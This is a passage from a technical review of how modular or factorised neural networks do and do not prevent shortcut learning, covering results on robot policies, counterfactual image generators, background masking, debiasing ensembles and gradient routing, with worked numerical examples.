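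The general theorem covers any number of factors. With the factors shifted to have a mean of zero, and flipped where necessary so that no minimum is further from zero than its maximum, the best code is modular exactly when every set of weights w satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k E[s_j s_k] > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²

Correlation affects the condition but can't outweigh the corners if they are all present. In the photographs with a correlation of 0.9, the code most likely to save energy by mixing uses the difference between animal and ground. Cows on sand and camels on grass require its constant to be 2, and the condition still holds because 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 is greater than 2. These unusual photographs make up only 5% of the set, but they are enough to keep the factors separate. Without them, animal and ground always match and the best code mixes the two.

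Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the linear theory with a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from modular to mixed. They then trained nonlinear networks, including one on realistic pictures of objects. Removing the corners of the data, where factors take extreme values together, caused more mixing than adding correlations that left the corners in place, even when both changes made the factors equally dependent. Their measure of mixing accounts for the other factors, so correlations in the data don't make a unit look mixed, as they might have with Béna and Goodman's probes.

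The result depends on the constraints. In one task, the network mixed even independent factors when the researchers removed the limits on activity. The requirement for perfect recovery matters just as much, because it makes even very rare combinations count. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some loss of accuracy to save energy, very rare points no longer affected the code. A few cows on sand might therefore have little effect on an ordinary network, which is allowed to get them wrong.

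### Is a perfect encoding enough?

Even if an encoding has one coordinate for the animal and another for the ground, a classifier may still rely on the ground. In the two-feature example, c and s were separate numbers, yet training gave s more than twice the weight of c. Roth and colleagues argue that separate coordinates at least make an irrelevant factor easier to discard. They found that HFS improved the prediction of factors most when labelled examples were scarce. On uncorrelated data, the relative gain rose from 4% to 45% as labels became fewer. Locatello and colleagues had earlier found no evidence that learning from disentangled representations took fewer examples.

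*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) shows that a readout, a final layer trained on a fixed representation, can learn a shortcut even when a correct rule is available and fits every training example. The representation starts from perfectly separate components, so two inputs are similar only to the extent that they share components.

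Their task has a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determines the category, and in context 2 the second feature does. Each feature has six values, three for category A and three for category B. The hardest version leaves out every training example in which the first feature indicates B and the second indicates A. The remaining examples give these answers:

| First feature, second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
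|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | A |
| A, B | A | B |
| B, B | B | B |
| B, A (test only) | B | A |

In the training rows, answering A in context 1 and B in context 2 is right two thirds of the time. A readout can use this shortcut and memorise the exceptions. It then gets every test example wrong, because the shortcut fails in both contexts on the missing row. If the training data omit only four of the nine feature combinations in that row, the shortcut is right 9/16 of the time, and far more models learn the correct rule.

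Each model in the theory scored either 100% or 0% on a given test. The score depended on the depth and activation function of the network that processed the components, because these determine how strongly the representation encodes single components, pairs and complete combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity may explain why studies disagree about the benefits of disentangling.

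Memorisation also causes milder errors. When the task is to add the values of two components, the readout gives part of the answer to the specific pair, which is no help with a new pair. Its predictions for new pairs shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values of each component that appear in training with every value of the other, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, a sum that should be 6 comes out as 4. With p = 3, it comes out at about 5.1. This resembles Jarvis and colleagues' finding that identifying features take a share of the answer.

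The theory covers only training on a fixed representation, and other ways of learning might avoid these errors. But the main prediction held when Lippl and Stachenfeld trained three kinds of deep image network end to end. All three did better than chance on the easier versions of the context task and worse than chance on the hardest.

### Robots that follow the camera angle

If missing combinations cause much of the trouble, collecting different data may help more than redesigning the representation. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) study networks that control robots using camera images and, usually, written instructions. Many learn from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from different laboratories. When the researchers told three such networks to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three instead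 tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

Each laboratory tends to use its own camera positions and tasks, so the view reveals which laboratory's tasks to expect. Xing and colleagues analyse a mixture of two equally large datasets. Let u be a relevant factor, such as the object's position, and v an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. The two factors are independent within each dataset. If the datasets share no values of either factor, the normalised mutual information is

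2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (D + 4)

where H is entropy in bits and D adds up the entropies of u and v in both datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each dataset, D is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each, D is 8 and the result is 1/3.

This supports their claim about diversity less strongly than it seems. In both cases, the viewpoint identifies the dataset with certainty, so I(u; v) stays at 1 bit. Diversity reduces the ratio only because it increases the total entropy. It may still make the shortcut harder to learn, but the formula doesn't show that.

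A second proposition concerns datasets that share some values:

2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) ≤ 1 − D / (D + 4 − K)

where K measures the overlap and ranges from 0 to 4. The bound holds if the shared values are equally common in both datasets, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose 95% of the animals in one collection are cows and 95% of its backgrounds are grass, independently of each other, while the other collection has the same proportions of camels and sand. Every combination occurs in both, so K is 4 and the bound is zero. Yet in the combined collection, animal and ground match in 90.5% of the photographs. Sharing values makes it possible to separate the factors, but it doesn't by itself remove the correlation.

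The experiments give better support for the practical advice. Xing and colleagues used two simulated datasets, each pairing a different range of viewpoints with a different set of object positions, then swapped the pairings for the test. More varied viewpoints within each dataset and smaller differences between the datasets reduced reliance on the viewpoint in all three networks. One network had already trained on large robot datasets but still relied on the viewpoint. More varied object positions helped the two networks that received instructions, but not the one that used only pictures.

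More varied viewpoints could also hurt performance. When the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoint, one network's success rate in the test fell to zero, because every new viewpoint was another clue to the task.

The researchers also fine-tuned a network called π₀ on a real robot arm. In the training data, one camera position always appeared with one object and its instruction, and a second position always appeared with another object and its instruction. In the test, they swapped the camera positions. People judged how often the robot did the task associated with the camera position instead of the one in the instruction.

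| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The artificial views supplied the missing combinations. Image generators split into shape, texture and background can do the same. In another test on a real robot, editing the pictures to swap objects between scenes reduced the shortcut score from 0.80 to 0.25, but in simulation it reduced the score only from 1.0 to 0.68. The experiments were small, and Xing and colleagues did not test whether a different architecture would have resisted the shortcut.

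Adding the third object gave the best result, even though the robot had still seen each of the first two objects from only one camera position. Seeing one object from both positions was enough for it to stop treating the viewpoint as part of the instruction.

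## When has factorising helped against shortcuts, and what did the work?

Some of the best results for factorised networks came from modules that produce combinations missing from the original data, the same remedy that worked for the robot. Others came from networks in which one module removes the background before another classifies the picture. In each case, the researchers added something besides the split, such as a pretrained part, an extra loss or a separate training set for each module.

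### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, split an image generator instead of a classifier. One module draws a mask m that marks the object's outline, another draws the object's texture f, and a third draws the background b. A fixed formula combines them:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The picture shows the texture where the mask is 1 and the background where it is 0.

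The shape, texture and background modules each receive random noise and a class label. All three receive the same label during training, but afterwards they can receive different ones, so a picture could have the shape of a cow, the texture of a camel and a background of sand. Drawing the three labels independently makes the background useless for predicting the shape.

Sauer and Geiger train an ordinary classifier on these pictures to predict the label that the shape module received. Using the background no longer reduces the classifier's error on these pictures, but someone still has to decide that shape is the core feature.

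### What holds the generators to their jobs

For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the three modules start as copies of BigGAN, an existing model that generates whole images. A reconstruction loss trains them so that their combined image matches the one the original BigGAN generates from the same noise and label. This loss can't enforce the split, because one module could generate the entire image while the mask hides another's output.

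Each module therefore has its own loss. The shape loss pushes every pixel of the mask towards 0 or 1 and keeps the object's area between 10% and 90% of the picture. A network pretrained to find the most conspicuous object helps produce the mask. The texture module has to match a grid of 36 small patches from the area where the mask is strongest, so it learns the object's surface but not its outline. The background loss uses the same pretrained network to penalise any conspicuous object in the background.

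Sauer and Geiger removed these losses one at a time. The table gives the Inception score, which is higher for recognisable and varied pictures, and the average share of the picture that the mask covers.

| Loss removed | Inception score | Share covered by mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 |

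Removing either the texture loss or the background loss improved the pictures, bringing their score close to BigGAN's 202.9, but the corresponding module then drew nearly everything. Although the modules had separate parameters and a suitable formula to combine them, training on the final picture alone would have favoured a bad division of work between them.

### What the classifiers gained

The first tests used three versions of the MNIST digits. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour during training. Double-coloured MNIST adds a matching background colour, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped and veined textures. During testing, the colours and textures are random, so only the shape identifies the digit.

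The table gives test accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network to use features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training sets, called environments. LNTL penalises a network for encoding a feature the designer has named as spurious, here colour.

| Training method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
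| Plus pictures from an unsplit generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| LNTL | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | – | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original plus recombined pictures | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row shows that extra generated pictures hardly help if they repeat the old combinations, so the gain came from recombining the parts. None of the new combinations occurred in the training data, so the data alone couldn't show how to separate a digit from its colour. The researchers built that information into the structure of the generator. For instance, a layer in the texture modules cuts their output into patches and shuffles them, which stops these modules from drawing a digit.

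Sauer and Geiger also tried to identify the core feature from the data. They trained separate classifiers for digit shape, digit colour and background colour, then tested them on sets where the colours matched the digit 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier scored about 85% on all three sets. The background classifier rose from 82.5% to 90.2% and was more accurate than the shape classifier on two of the three sets. Only the change in its accuracy across the sets showed that background colour was a shortcut, and detecting such a change requires data with different strengths of correlation.

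The gains were smaller on ImageNet. The classifier had a shared body and three final layers, one each for shape, texture and background. When shape and texture conflicted, the shape layer followed the shape 54.8% of the time, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network. The whole classifier's accuracy on normal pictures fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, is used to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. One test set gives each object a background from another picture of its own class, and another gives it a random background. Training with recombined pictures reduced the accuracy gap between the two test sets from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Most of that reduction came from a fall in accuracy on matching backgrounds, from 86.2% to 83.4%, while accuracy on random backgrounds rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%.

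Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to differences between generated and real pictures. The real photographs that made up half of each training batch may also contribute. With the same half-and-half mix in the cow and camel example, the ground would still match the animal in 72.5% of the pictures.

### Attributes outside the three-way split

The generator can recombine only the factors that its modules separate. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues object that a fixed split into shape, texture and background doesn't suit data with other factors, such as hair colour and gender in photographs of faces. They also point out that new combinations become harder to generate as confounding increases. Confounding occurs when a common cause makes two attributes vary together. For example, a photographer's choice of location affects both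 the animals and the ground in the picture.

Their measure of confounding compares observing an attribute with setting it. For attributes Z₁ and Z₂, the directed information is

I(Z₁ → Z₂) = E[log p(Z₁ | Z₂) / p(Z₁ | do(Z₂))]

where E is an average over the data and do(Z₂) means that someone sets Z₂ from outside. Reddy and colleagues assume that neither attribute influences the other. Setting one then leaves the other's distribution unchanged, so p(Z₁ | do(Z₂)) = p(Z₁). Adding the directed information in both directions gives

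I(Z₁ → Z₂) + I(Z₂ → Z₁) = 2I(Z₁; Z₂)

or twice the mutual information. For two balanced yes-or-no attributes that agree 95% of the time, this is 1.43 bits out of a possible 2.

The total depends on this assumption. If cows stand on grass because they are cows, setting the animal also changes the ground, so one of the two terms is zero and the total is only 0.71 bits. The paper also treats the measure as proportional to correlation, which it isn't. When agreement falls from 95% to 90%, the correlation drops by about a ninth, from 0.9 to 0.8, but the measure drops by about a quarter, to 1.06 bits. It is therefore safer to call the measure mutual information.

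Reddy and colleagues propose CONIC, a method that changes one attribute at a time. With the animal photographs, it would learn to turn camels on grass into cows on grass, then apply the same change to camels on sand to produce cows on sand. Two pretrained networks check that the animal has changed and the ground hasn't.

This avoids a fixed set of modules, but it requires attribute labels and some examples that break the correlation. If 95% of each species appear on their usual background, a collection of 500 cows and 500 camels contains only 25 camels on grass. At 99%, it contains five.

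The researchers compared the methods on harder versions of MNIST, in which the digits 0 to 4 were always thin in the training data and 5 to 9 always thick. They also trained classifiers to recognise hair colour in CelebA and tested them on blond men, who are rare in that dataset.

| Training method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
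| IRM | 55.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| Shape, texture and background generators | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| CONIC | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

The three-way generator did slightly worse than using no generator on two of the four tests. One likely reason is that its shape module determines both the digit and its line thickness, so recombining the modules' outputs can't separate them. CONIC also took under three minutes to train on each digit dataset, while the three-way generator took more than 100 minutes.

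The result on faces is less convincing. CONIC added 10,000 pictures of blond men to the training data. Since the test contained only blond men, a classifier that predicted "blond" more often would also have scored higher.

### One module for each kind of damage

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, kept modules apart by giving each one its own training data. They altered pictures in six ways, including blurring, adding noise, inverting the colours and rotating by 90 degrees. The networks trained on clean pictures and on pictures with a single alteration, and were tested on 160 combinations of two to six alterations.

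For the modular design, the researchers first trained a network on clean pictures and froze it. They then trained one module for each kind of damage, such as blurring or inversion, to turn the network's internal encoding of a damaged picture into its encoding of the clean version. A picture that is both blurred and inverted passes through both modules.

They compared this design with two monolithic networks, both trained on all the damaged pictures together. The second also had a loss that rewarded encoding a picture in the same way whatever the damage. On letters and digits, everyday objects, and faces, the modular network had the highest average accuracy however many kinds of damage were combined, except on faces with two kinds, where the second monolithic network was slightly better.

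That second network trained on matched clean and damaged versions of each picture but did only slightly better than the first, so the paired data doesn't explain the modular network's advantage. The researchers also gave the modular network information that the monolithic networks didn't get about which kinds of damage each test picture contained.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. The main results come from a single random start, which the researchers chose from three as the most instructive. Results for the modular network varied much more between starts, mainly because the procedure for choosing where to insert each module was unreliable. With a different start, the modular network did better on some combinations and substantially worse on others.

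Mason and colleagues showed that modules trained on separate data can work together in new combinations, which is useful when a shortcut results from missing combinations. They did not test shortcuts directly. Every training picture appeared with every kind of damage, so the damage never predicted the label.

### Removing the background before classification

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) divided the task into stages. An existing segmentation model splits a picture into objects. For each object, the system replaces everything else with grey and crops the picture. The ready-made classifier CLIP then labels each result, and the system chooses which object to use for its answer.

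Waterbirds is a common test for shortcuts. Its pictures show waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and ordinary accuracy in the other columns. The ImageNet-9 pictures have random backgrounds.

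| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Object chosen without the label | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
| Object chosen using the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

The result in the last row is not achievable in practice, because it requires knowing the true label. For each picture, it uses the object for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. This could inflate the score, since a picture with more objects gives more chances to get the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues present it as a way to judge the masks and report that it closely approximates using the true foreground.

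In the middle row, the system uses the confidence of five classifiers to choose the object. The gains are then smaller on three datasets, and on ImageNet-9 the system does worse than CLIP with the whole picture. Cutting out objects now works well, but it is still difficult to choose the relevant one, which amounts to deciding which feature is the core one.

Masks can also show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the background. CounterAnimals compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 percentage points lower in uncommon surroundings, and still 8.5 points lower when the background was replaced with grey. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that many of the photographs with uncommon surroundings are harder to classify, whatever the background.

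The mask's position in the network also matters. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) tested masks that showed the true outline of each bird. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.2% when the mask was applied to the input image, but 84.0% when it was applied to features the network had already computed from the whole image. By that stage, the features at the bird's position also contain information about the background, and a picture of the mask would not reveal this leakage.

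Aniraj and colleagues' own system learns the mask. A selector receives the whole picture and chooses regions, and a predictor receives only those regions. Because the two train jointly, the selector can learn to encode the answer in its choice of regions, a problem Liu and colleagues found in text. Training therefore includes losses that make the selected regions form consistent object parts.

On ImageNet-9, their system scored 93.5% with matching backgrounds and 91.1% with random ones. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network of the same size, scored 93.1% and 87.1%. Here the gap between matching and random backgrounds was smaller (2.4 points against 6.0) because the system did better on random backgrounds, without doing worse on matching ones.

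Removing the background can still lower accuracy on some pictures if the classifier learned to use it. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test of a trained model on 1,000 Waterbirds pictures. Showing the model only the foreground raised its worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%, but its accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell by about nine points, so its average accuracy hardly changed. Given only the background, the model had a worst-group accuracy of 30.3%.

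### Swapping backgrounds instead

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses masks only to prepare the training data. A detector separates the foreground from the background, another network fills the hole left in the background, and the system pastes foregrounds onto backgrounds from other pictures. The final classifier is monolithic and receives whole pictures, so it needs no mask after training.

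The detector learns from its own target. For Waterbirds, people marked the patches that belonged to the bird in 287 pictures, about 5% of the training set. To choose a background without background labels, the method picks a class at random, then takes the background from a picture of that class. This works because class and background are strongly correlated in the original data.

The most demanding test removed every training picture of a bird on the wrong background. Ordinary training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the highest error, reached only 27.6%, because the groups it should have protected were missing from the training data. An earlier method that used exact outlines of all the birds reached 79.1%, and background swapping beat that method by 13.1 percentage points.

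The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered little. Scrambled pixels, or no filling at all, often gave strong results. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the new combinations, as it did with the recombined digits. But the method depends on people knowing that the spurious feature is in the background. It would not help with a feature on the object itself, such as an ear tag that only the cows wear.

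Other recent methods also recombine objects and backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains an encoder on pairs of pictures that show the same object in different artificial scenes. According to the paper, ordinary cropping and colour changes can't produce such pairs, because both versions keep the original background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains a network to encode an object in many random scenes the same way a frozen network encodes the object alone.

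### How much does modularity add by itself?

Few experiments separate the effect of modularity from the effect of the extra information. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) cites a large comparison of robots with frozen image encoders. In that comparison, encoding each object separately worked better than encoding the whole scene when lighting, textures or clutter changed. These changes test whether a robot copes with a new appearance, not whether it still acts correctly when a correlation that predicted the right action is reversed.

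*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that splitting a model into experts, as mixture-of-experts models do, isn't enough to stop it learning spurious correlations, and may even encourage them because each expert learns from less data. A correlation that fails in the whole dataset may hold perfectly in one expert's share. The paper offers this as an argument, not an experimental result.

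The closest thing to a direct comparison is a short report by Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*. They added penalties that push a network towards sparse, specialised features that several training environments can share. They tested the network on a version of coloured MNIST whose test set reverses the correlation between colour and label.

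| Training method | Without modular penalties | With modular penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| IRM | 67.7% | 71.9% |

The penalties added three or four percentage points, while IRM added more than 30 by using the differences between environments. A second type of network showed a similar pattern. Ashok and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report how much they varied between runs, so the small gain from modularity is less certain than the large gain from knowing which environment each example came from.

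## Can a shortcut be confined to one part of a network and removed?

If a trained network relies on a shortcut, an engineer might try to find the part responsible and delete it. This works only if such a part exists. Engineers can look for one in an existing network, or train a network so that it learns the shortcut in a part they chose in advance.

### Where trained networks keep a shortcut

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tried to locate shortcuts by training different layers on different data. They divided each of four image networks into six blocks, the last being the layer that turns features into an answer. They trained two copies of a network in parallel, one on clean pictures, where the spurious feature is uninformative, and the other on skewed versions of the same pictures, where it usually matches the label. The copies shared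 some blocks, which learned from only one of the two datasets, while the remaining blocks adapted to the shared ones.

The spurious features were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of everyday pictures in CIFAR-10, the background in Waterbirds, and gender as a clue to hair colour in CelebA. In the more extreme version, the researchers replaced 127 of every 128 clean pictures with skewed ones. A ResNet-18 network then misclassified 18.2% of clean Waterbirds test pictures, compared with 2.1% after training on clean pictures.

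Two measures divide up this added error. For a set of blocks B, they are

encoding(B) = error(all skewed) − error(B clean, rest skewed)

forgetting(B) = error(B skewed, rest clean) − error(all clean)

where "clean" and "skewed" refer to the training data. Encoding is the error that disappears if B learns from clean pictures, and forgetting is the error that remains if only B learns from skewed ones. The table gives the results for single blocks on CIFAR-10, as percentages of the added error.

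| Network | Encoding, largest block | Encoding, sum of six | Forgetting, largest block | Forgetting, sum of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 48.8% | 150.8% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 143.9% | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| VGG-11 | 53.0% | 108.2% | 10.0% | 20.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 76.4% | 136.4% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the shortcut depends on interactions between layers. Keeping any one of several middle blocks clean prevents much of the damage, so the blocks' shares of the damage overlap. If the shortcut were in one block, that block would account for all of the damage and the others for none. A single skewed block does little harm, because the clean blocks around it adapt to it.

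They also measured how encoding and forgetting grow as B expands from the first block to the last. Early and middle blocks contribute most of the encoding, and the final layer contributes most of the forgetting. When only the final layer learned from clean pictures, between 67% and 88% of the added error disappeared, so the earlier blocks, which learned from skewed pictures, must have kept most of the information about the core feature. When only the final layer learned from skewed pictures, it caused at most 0.6% of the added error on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and up to 17.5% on CelebA. The final layer is therefore a good place to repair a shortcut, although the shortcut mostly originates earlier. The repair still requires pictures in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label.

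The location of a shortcut within a network also varies. Networks encoded the blended digit in earlier blocks than they did gender. Dataset and network type together explained more than 80% of the variation in location.

### Splitting a trained world model

Another possibility is to rewrite a monolithic model as a set of modules and then inspect the connections between them. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, develop a theory of this for world models. They represent a world model as a transducer, a device that receives an input x at each step, produces an output y and updates a hidden memory from r to r′. Two transducers T and U combine into a larger one, V, by multiplication:

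V(y, z, r′, s′ | x, r, s) = T(y, r′ | x, r) × U(z, s′ | x, y, s)

Here T produces y from x, and U produces z from x and y. For example, in a simple grid world, one transducer can track an agent's column and another its row.

Decomposition starts from V and looks for T and U. Boyd and colleagues prove that a transducer can generate a set of output probabilities exactly when future inputs have no influence on past outputs. It follows that an exact split into "first y, then z" requires

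P(past z | past and future x, y) = P(past z | past x, y)

Suppose a world model generates videos, with y as the animal's position and z as the ground. If the ground affects where the animal walks next, later positions contain information about the earlier ground, so the split fails in that order. Boyd and colleagues define two measures for finding workable splits. Intransducibility applies when the hidden variables are available, while acausality requires only the observable signals. Their analysis covers networks without feedback.

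An exact decomposition gives every output the same probability as before, so it preserves any dependence the model has learned. If a world model has learned that cows stand on grass 95% of the time, U will produce grass for 95% of the cows that T produces. Two unconnected modules couldn't reproduce this. The split turns the dependence into a visible connection from T to U, which an engineer could cut or replace, as with the ground module in the earlier example. But the split doesn't show which connections are spurious, since a real influence of one variable on another would look the same.

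### Training one module to absorb the shortcut

Engineers can isolate a shortcut during training instead of searching for it in a finished network. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a simple "bias-only" module that predicts the label from the spurious feature alone. They freeze it, then train a main module on the error of the two modules' combined prediction. Because the frozen module already uses the spurious feature, learning it again in the main module does little to reduce that error. After training, they discard the bias-only module and use the main one alone.

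If p is the main module's probability for a class and b the bias-only module's, the simplest combination, called a product of experts, is

combined probability ∝ p × b

With two classes, this amounts to adding log-odds, so we can apply it directly to the example in which c is right 80% of the time and s 95%. The best combined predictor is still 1.386c + 2.944s. If the frozen module outputs ws, the main module learns the remainder:

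1.386c + (2.944 − w)s

| Frozen module | Main module learns | Main module alone, training | Main module alone, s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.386c + 2.944s | 95% | 5% |
| 1.000s | 1.386c + 1.944s | 95% | 5% |
| 2.000s | 1.386c + 0.944s | 80% | 80% |
| 2.944s | 1.386c | 80% | 80% |
| 5.000s | 1.386c − 2.056s | 5% | 95% |

The main module follows c when w is between 1.558 and 4.330. Below that range, it still follows the shortcut. Above it, the main module learns to predict the opposite of s, so it scores very well on the reversed test but no better than guessing when s is random. The range corresponds to the frozen module treating s as right between about 83% and 98.7% of the time, while s is actually right 95% of the time. The method therefore works with a moderately inaccurate bias-only module, but not with one that has learned only a small part of the shortcut.

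### When the two kinds of evidence are not independent

Clark and colleagues derive the product by assuming that the spurious feature and everything else in the input are independent given the label, as c and s are in the example. They tested what happens when this assumption fails on MNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added two symbols to the second sentence. The one at the start usually revealed the answer, and the one at the end showed whether the first symbol was reliable.

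The bias-only module used only the first symbol. When the end symbol marked the first one as unreliable, the main module learned to cancel the bias-only module's prediction. Used alone in these cases, the main module gave an average probability of 22.5% to the class indicated by the first symbol, when it should have given about 33%. The last row of the table above shows a stronger version of this effect.

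A second method, the learned mixin, adjusts the weight given to the bias-only module for each input x. It raises b to the power g(x), where g is a learned, non-negative function. In the same test, g was close to zero when the first symbol was unreliable and about 1.9 otherwise, and the overcompensation disappeared.

The extra freedom brings back an old problem. In the two-feature example, if g is a constant and the main module's weight on s is v, the best combined predictor requires only that

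2.944g + v = 2.944

Training can satisfy this with g = 0 and the entire shortcut in the main module. Clark and colleagues found that g fell close to zero on some datasets, so they added a penalty on uncertain predictions from the bias part, which pushes g up. Too strong a penalty would also do harm in the example, because the main module starts to contradict s once g exceeds about 1.47.

The table compares the methods on test sets where the spurious correlation no longer holds. The scores are accuracy for the first three datasets, F1 for the fourth and exact matches for the last.

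| Test set | Ordinary training | Product | Learned mixin | Learned mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI with an added symbol, now random | 69.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Picture questions whose usual answers have changed | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Sentence pairs that share the same words | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Reading questions with a distracting sentence | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
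| Trivia questions about places, absent from training | 41.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |

On the first dataset, a model trained without the correlation scored 78.9, so the ensembles recovered most of the loss. The last column is less reliable than it looks, because Clark and colleagues had no other data with a suitable shift and so chose the penalty's strength using the test set. On the word-sharing test, giving more weight to examples that the bias-only module got wrong scored highest, at 69.2.

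The gains came with lower scores on ordinary test data. On reading questions without distracting sentences, the score fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues note that the main module learns little from examples the bias-only module already answers well, which in effect shrinks the training set.

The result also depended on how much the researchers knew about the shortcut. For the reading questions, one bias-only module chose sentences that shared distinctive words with the question. A second version ignored pronouns and numbers, because the distracting sentences never contained the question's pronouns or numbers. This closer match to the test raised the final score from 48.3 to 51.8.

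### Choosing which data update which parameters

The bias-only method needs a separate predictor for the shortcut. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead control where a single network stores what it learns from each example. The user attaches a mask m to each example, with a value for selected parts of the network. If a is the output of one of these parts, the network replaces it with

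m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no update back through it. The network's prediction is therefore the same whatever the mask. With m = 1, the part learns from the example as usual, and with m = 0, the error no longer reaches it along that path.

In a first test, an encoder compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the pictures. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first sixteen numbers and 5 to 9 to the other sixteen, and added a penalty on large encodings. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new decoder on only the second sixteen numbers. This decoder could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The test is demanding because ordinary encoders trained on one set of five digits can also encode the other set well.

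The next experiment used a language model with 303 million parameters, which predicted text in tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, whenever the next token was "California", the prediction error could update the middle layers only through one chosen coordinate of the network's internal state. After training, that coordinate was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the restriction had applied only to "California". Increasing the coordinate's value made the model write about California.

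The researchers also tried to remove a topic from a small model. They added spare units to the model, routed stories that mentioned trees or forests to those units, and deleted the units after training. When every such story was labelled, data filtering, which leaves out the unwanted stories and trains from scratch, was the best method for lasting removal. When only some were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

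Deleting part of a network can damage its performance on unrelated text. In a test on a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief further training on ordinary text and two biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 higher on the hazardous biology texts and 0.03 higher on ordinary text than before the deletion. The deletion had therefore removed something specific to biology, but its lasting effect was much smaller than the initial one.

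### Absorption

Filtering fails on unlabelled examples because the network still learns from them as usual. Cloud and colleagues attribute routing's advantage to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen region. These features also activate on similar unlabelled examples and reduce the error on them, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

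The two-feature example shows how this might work. Suppose the context module has already learned 2.944s from labelled data, and both modules then train on unlabelled examples. The combined predictor already has enough weight on s, so training doesn't push the core module to add more. The context module works like the frozen module in a bias-only ensemble.

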